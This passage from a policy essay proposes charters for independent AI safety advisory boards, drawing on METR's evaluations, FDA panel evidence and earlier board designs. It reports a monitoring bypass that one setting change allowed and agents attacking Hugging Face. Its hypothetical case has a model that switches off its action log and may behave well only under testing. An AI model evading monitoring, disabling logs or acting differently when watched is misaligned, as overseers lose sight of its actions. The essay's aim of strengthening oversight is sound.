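The disclosure clause covers personal ties because people in AI safety often know each other well. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. That standard may be too strict for such a small field, but a member whose close friend leads the project under review should not be the one who decides whether the friendship affects her judgement.

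Labs and evaluators already accept some limits on financial ties. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that rules out companies owning their evaluators, doing other significant business with them, or paying them based on their findings.

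The charter clause is stricter because it also covers rivals' money and later jobs. Nuclear regulation, banking supervision and auditing already use similar cooling-off periods. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on letting outside evaluators work inside labs, warns that such periods restrict people's careers and could make recruitment harder. Two years is a long time in AI, so a lab that struggled to fill its board could reasonably try one year first.

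Anthropic, which pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, has also acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own reviewers, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Until such funding exists, a lab can at least pay in advance. For a board that costs $2 million a year, that would mean $10 million for the first five years.

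METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 shows why a board needs analysts who can use the company's systems. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. METR reported that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Part-time advisers reading a slide deck would almost certainly have missed them.

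Charnock and colleagues recommend that a lab grant evaluators' requests for information by default and explain any refusal. They also warn that courts may be able to demand documents the lab has shared, and that employees may censor themselves when outsiders are present.

A right to speak to the board will not help much if employees are afraid to use it. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that the company's handling of the matter had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", though they gave only their own side. A lab should therefore tell all staff in writing what they can share with the board, before anyone needs to speak to it.

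Charnock and colleagues point out that fixed triggers for consultation can fail because many of the relevant events are visible only inside the company. If safety staff disagree about a model and their manager decides the disagreement is minor, the board may never hear of it. The employees' right to contact the board directly partly remedies this.

### Comparison with two earlier proposals

*How to design an AI ethics board* covers most of the same choices, from how members join to whether their decisions bind the company. Schuett and colleagues list the options for each and reason about which would reduce risk. They say most choices depend on context, and they do not recommend a single design.

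Removing a board member should require a special majority and a special reason, and should never be a response to the member's substantive decisions. Indirect funding is preferable. The board should also be able to call its own meetings, because otherwise it would be unable to respond to emergencies.

Proposals differ on who should choose a board's later members. Schuett and colleagues argue that a board is more independent if it appoints new members itself. This keeps the company out of the selection, but the board may choose friends or people who share its blind spots. Having outside bodies nominate members reduces that risk, although it gives those bodies some influence. No study compares the two methods, so a lab could reasonably choose either.

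The larger difference concerns binding decisions. Schuett and colleagues expect a board with legally binding powers to be more effective and more credible, but they also expect many companies to refuse to create one. They point out that a company could still break a binding contract, although it would be liable for doing so. Under one of their options, the company's directors could override the board if they reached the same voting majority. The charter in the table is weaker because the directors can reject any advice if they give reasons and wait.

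Both designs use a contract between the company and a separate legal body. A contract is harder to abandon than an announcement. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI abandoned Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-like access. If OpenAI had put that promise in a contract, the evaluators could have tried to enforce it.

Caputo's model is independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and are hard for a president to dismiss. He would give similar protections to a lab's internal safety teams. The company's directors would ratify appointments to these teams, a separate fund would pay for their work, and they would report straight to the directors rather than through the chief executive.

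Protection from dismissal and a separate fund also appear in the table, so both proposals address the same main threats. But Caputo wants to protect employees, who know the company's systems better than outsiders and can work on them every day. Members of an outside board have careers elsewhere, so they can usually criticise the company at less personal risk. A lab could use both, with a protected internal team producing the evidence and an external board questioning it. Schuett and colleagues warn that staff may assess a model less thoroughly if they assume the board will catch their mistakes.

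Both proposals depend on directors who will stand up to management. Caputo recalls that OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of them were replaced over time. A charter that sends disputes to the directors would have been of limited use that week. This is one reason for the publication clauses, which let the advisory board appeal to people outside the company.

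Caputo also admits that insulated teams slow a company down and use resources that could go into beneficial products. He notes that American courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies, for broadly similar reasons. The courts' objection concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it does not prevent a company from adopting the same protections by contract.

### How far the drug-panel evidence transfers

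The measured evidence comes mostly from FDA panels, and four differences limit how much it can tell an AI lab.

Every member of a lab's own board has a tie to the sponsor. Pham-Kanter's odds ratio of 1.49 describes a minority of members on panels where most people had no such tie. Suppose each of nine members would have a 40% chance of supporting a release if she had no connection to the lab. A majority would then support it about 27% of the time. If the odds ratio applied to all nine, each member's chance would rise to about 50%, and so would the chance of a majority.

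This effect is much larger than when three members of a 12-person panel have ties. The estimate relies on the same assumptions as the earlier one, and also assumes that a board fee influences members as much as ties to drug companies do, which may be untrue if the fee is fixed and comes from a trust. Still, it suggests that limiting members' financial ties matters at least as much at a lab as at the FDA.

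The second difference is that an FDA panel advises a regulator that can refuse the drug, while a lab's board can only advise the company that wants to sell the model. The FDA's 88% agreement with its panels is therefore no guide to how often a lab would follow its board's advice. Apollo Research similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

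AI experts without ties to labs are harder to find than doctors without ties to drug companies. The FDA filled its opioid panels with only one waiver across 496 invitations. By contrast, a Byline Times investigation found that a supposedly independent United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest, according to the headline of Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with a past connection to a lab would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise.

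Safety advisory boards need far fewer people than a system of drug panels, though. Five labs with nine-seat boards would need 45 members, and not all of them would have to be specialists in AI models. Lawyers, statisticians and experts in biological weapons can have useful knowledge without having worked with a lab. People with disqualifying ties could still give evidence without voting.

The labs could also share one board, which Schuett and colleagues note could build up more expertise by working for several companies. Its members would no longer depend on a single lab. That might reduce their bias, although Pham-Kanter's results for members with several ties are too imprecise to show it. But the labs would have to trust the same nine people with all their secrets, and the clause against accepting rivals' money would need an exception for the shared fee.

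Finally, labs decide on releases much faster than the FDA decides on drugs. METR received access to GPT-5 only four weeks before OpenAI released it, and a board starting from nothing could do little in that time. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, went to OpenAI to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, they planned two days on site but needed six. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators still could not query the model involved.

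The 21 days in the consultation clause are enough only if the board's analysts already know the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access for evaluators for much the same reason. The simultaneous voting clause is the easiest to transfer. It takes almost no effort, and people on an AI board probably follow confident colleagues about as readily as doctors do.

### A dispute over a release

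A hypothetical lab called Calder has a nine-member board. The lab's new model can work for hours without supervision. In early tests, the model switched off the log of its actions in 40 of 2,000 runs. After extra training, it did so in three of 2,000. Some of Calder's safety staff believe the training mostly solved the problem, while others suspect the model learned to behave well only in those tests. Customers will start about a million runs a day, so even the lower rate would leave about 1,500 runs a day without a full log.

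Under the weak charter, Calder consults the board on "significant safety matters" and appoints its members for one-year terms that Calder can renew. Members sign an agreement to keep everything they learn secret. The strong charter contains the eleven clauses.

| Day | Weak charter | Strong charter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calder sets the release for day 22. Managers think the problem is solved and do not tell the board. | Calder sets the release for day 22 and consults the board the same day. The board's analysts start reading the test records. |
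| 4 | The board still knows nothing about the model. | An engineer tells the analysts that the extra training used the same scenarios as the tests. |
| 9 | A safety researcher complains, so Calder arranges a one-hour call with the board. It sends ten slides, which report a fall of more than 90%. | The analysts finish 2,000 runs in new scenarios. The model switches off the log in 24 of them. |
| 12 | Managers ask whether the training made the model safer. All nine members say yes. | Three members have added the question of whether to release the model. After hearing both groups of safety staff, the board votes 7–2 to wait until Calder keeps the log on a system the model cannot reach. |
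| 15 | Seven members email the chief executive to oppose the release. He thanks them for their input. | Calder asks the board to redact its description of how the model switched off the log. The board agrees. |
| 19 | The chief executive has not replied further. | The board publishes its advice and notes that the redaction does not affect its conclusion. |
| 20 | Calder's marketing staff finish the announcement. | The directors reject the advice and publish their reasons. They say that the risk is small and a rival is about to release a similar model. The 14-day wait begins. |
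| 22 | Calder releases the model and announces that its independent board reviewed the safety tests. | The original release date passes. |
| 24 | A member drafts a public reply. Calder's lawyers remind her of the secrecy agreement, and she resigns without explaining why. | Two large customers ask Calder for a separate log before they will use the model. |
| 34 | Calder has filled her seat with someone it knows well. | Calder releases the model with a separate log, which its engineers finished on day 31. |

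Seven members oppose the release under both charters, so the strong charter gives them better evidence rather than making them braver or more cautious. The rate in the new scenarios was eight times the rate Calder had measured, which would mean about 12,000 affected runs a day. Under the strong charter, customers also learn of the objection while Calder can still respond.

The directors never accept the board's advice. They change the product because two customers read the advice, and less careful customers might not have asked. If they hadn't, Calder could have released the model on day 34 without the separate log and still followed every clause.

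The strong charter delays the release by 12 days. If the analysts had found nothing in the new scenarios, the board might have supported the original date. But a board can also be wrong, and if the model had switched off the log only because of a fault in the new test, Calder would have lost 12 days to its rival for little benefit.

### Objections to advisory boards

Critics can reasonably say that boards make companies look responsible without changing how the companies behave. The tobacco companies, DuPont and Axon all gained some credibility from advisers whose concerns they ignored or never sought. SE Gyges makes this kind of argument about METR. Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

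The record of outside evaluators at Anthropic is a little more encouraging. After METR found a fault that left some agents' activity unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. Fixing a fault demands much less of a company than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat more demanding advice. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

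A strong charter makes it harder for a lab to use its board for show, because the lab can cite the board only in words its members approve. The charter cannot make the lab follow good advice. Experts have the most power to demand such a charter before they join, when the lab wants their names and has not yet announced them. If the lab refuses, they can decline to join, and outsiders can learn something from the unfilled seats.

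Company directors may object that an advisory board's veto would leave them responsible for decisions they do not control. If the advisory board blocked a release and the company ran out of money, the directors would have to answer to shareholders and staff, while the advisers could return to their universities. This is a good argument against a veto. Schuett and colleagues add that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over, and that an advisory board with substantial powers would need oversight.

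The charter in the table avoids most of this problem because the directors make the final decision. They accept a 14-day wait, but companies often agree in advance to limits on their later choices, for instance when they borrow money. The emergency exception lets the directors act at once if waiting would be more dangerous, though they would still have to publish their reasons so that people could judge whether the emergency was real.

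Secrecy is a harder objection at AI labs. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

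A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's work in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report because the information could help other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A board can therefore publish its conclusions while some of the evidence stays secret, but the public may have to take those conclusions on trust.

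Under a worse arrangement, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's (2026) post on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it. Readers cannot know whether METR would have written something harsher without the approval process. The publication clause gives the company no such right, but the outside lawyer who settles disputes over technical secrets would need help from someone who could judge whether a detail would benefit a rival.

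Some people would prefer audits or regulation to advisory boards. Regulators do have the most important power, which is to stop a release, and boards lack it. Auditors can check a company's claims more thoroughly than part-time advisers can. Caputo, who wants stronger safeguards inside labs, still thinks some external regulation would be necessary.

But an auditor could find that Calder had followed its own safety framework perfectly and have no opinion on whether Calder should release a model that sometimes switches off its log. A board can give that opinion and can use the auditor's findings to form it.

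Stronger outside bodies may also take years to set up. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. A lab can set up an advisory board much sooner, but it should not then use the board to argue against regulation. If governments later create a regulator that can block a release, the board could also send its advice and votes to that regulator, which would not profit from sales.
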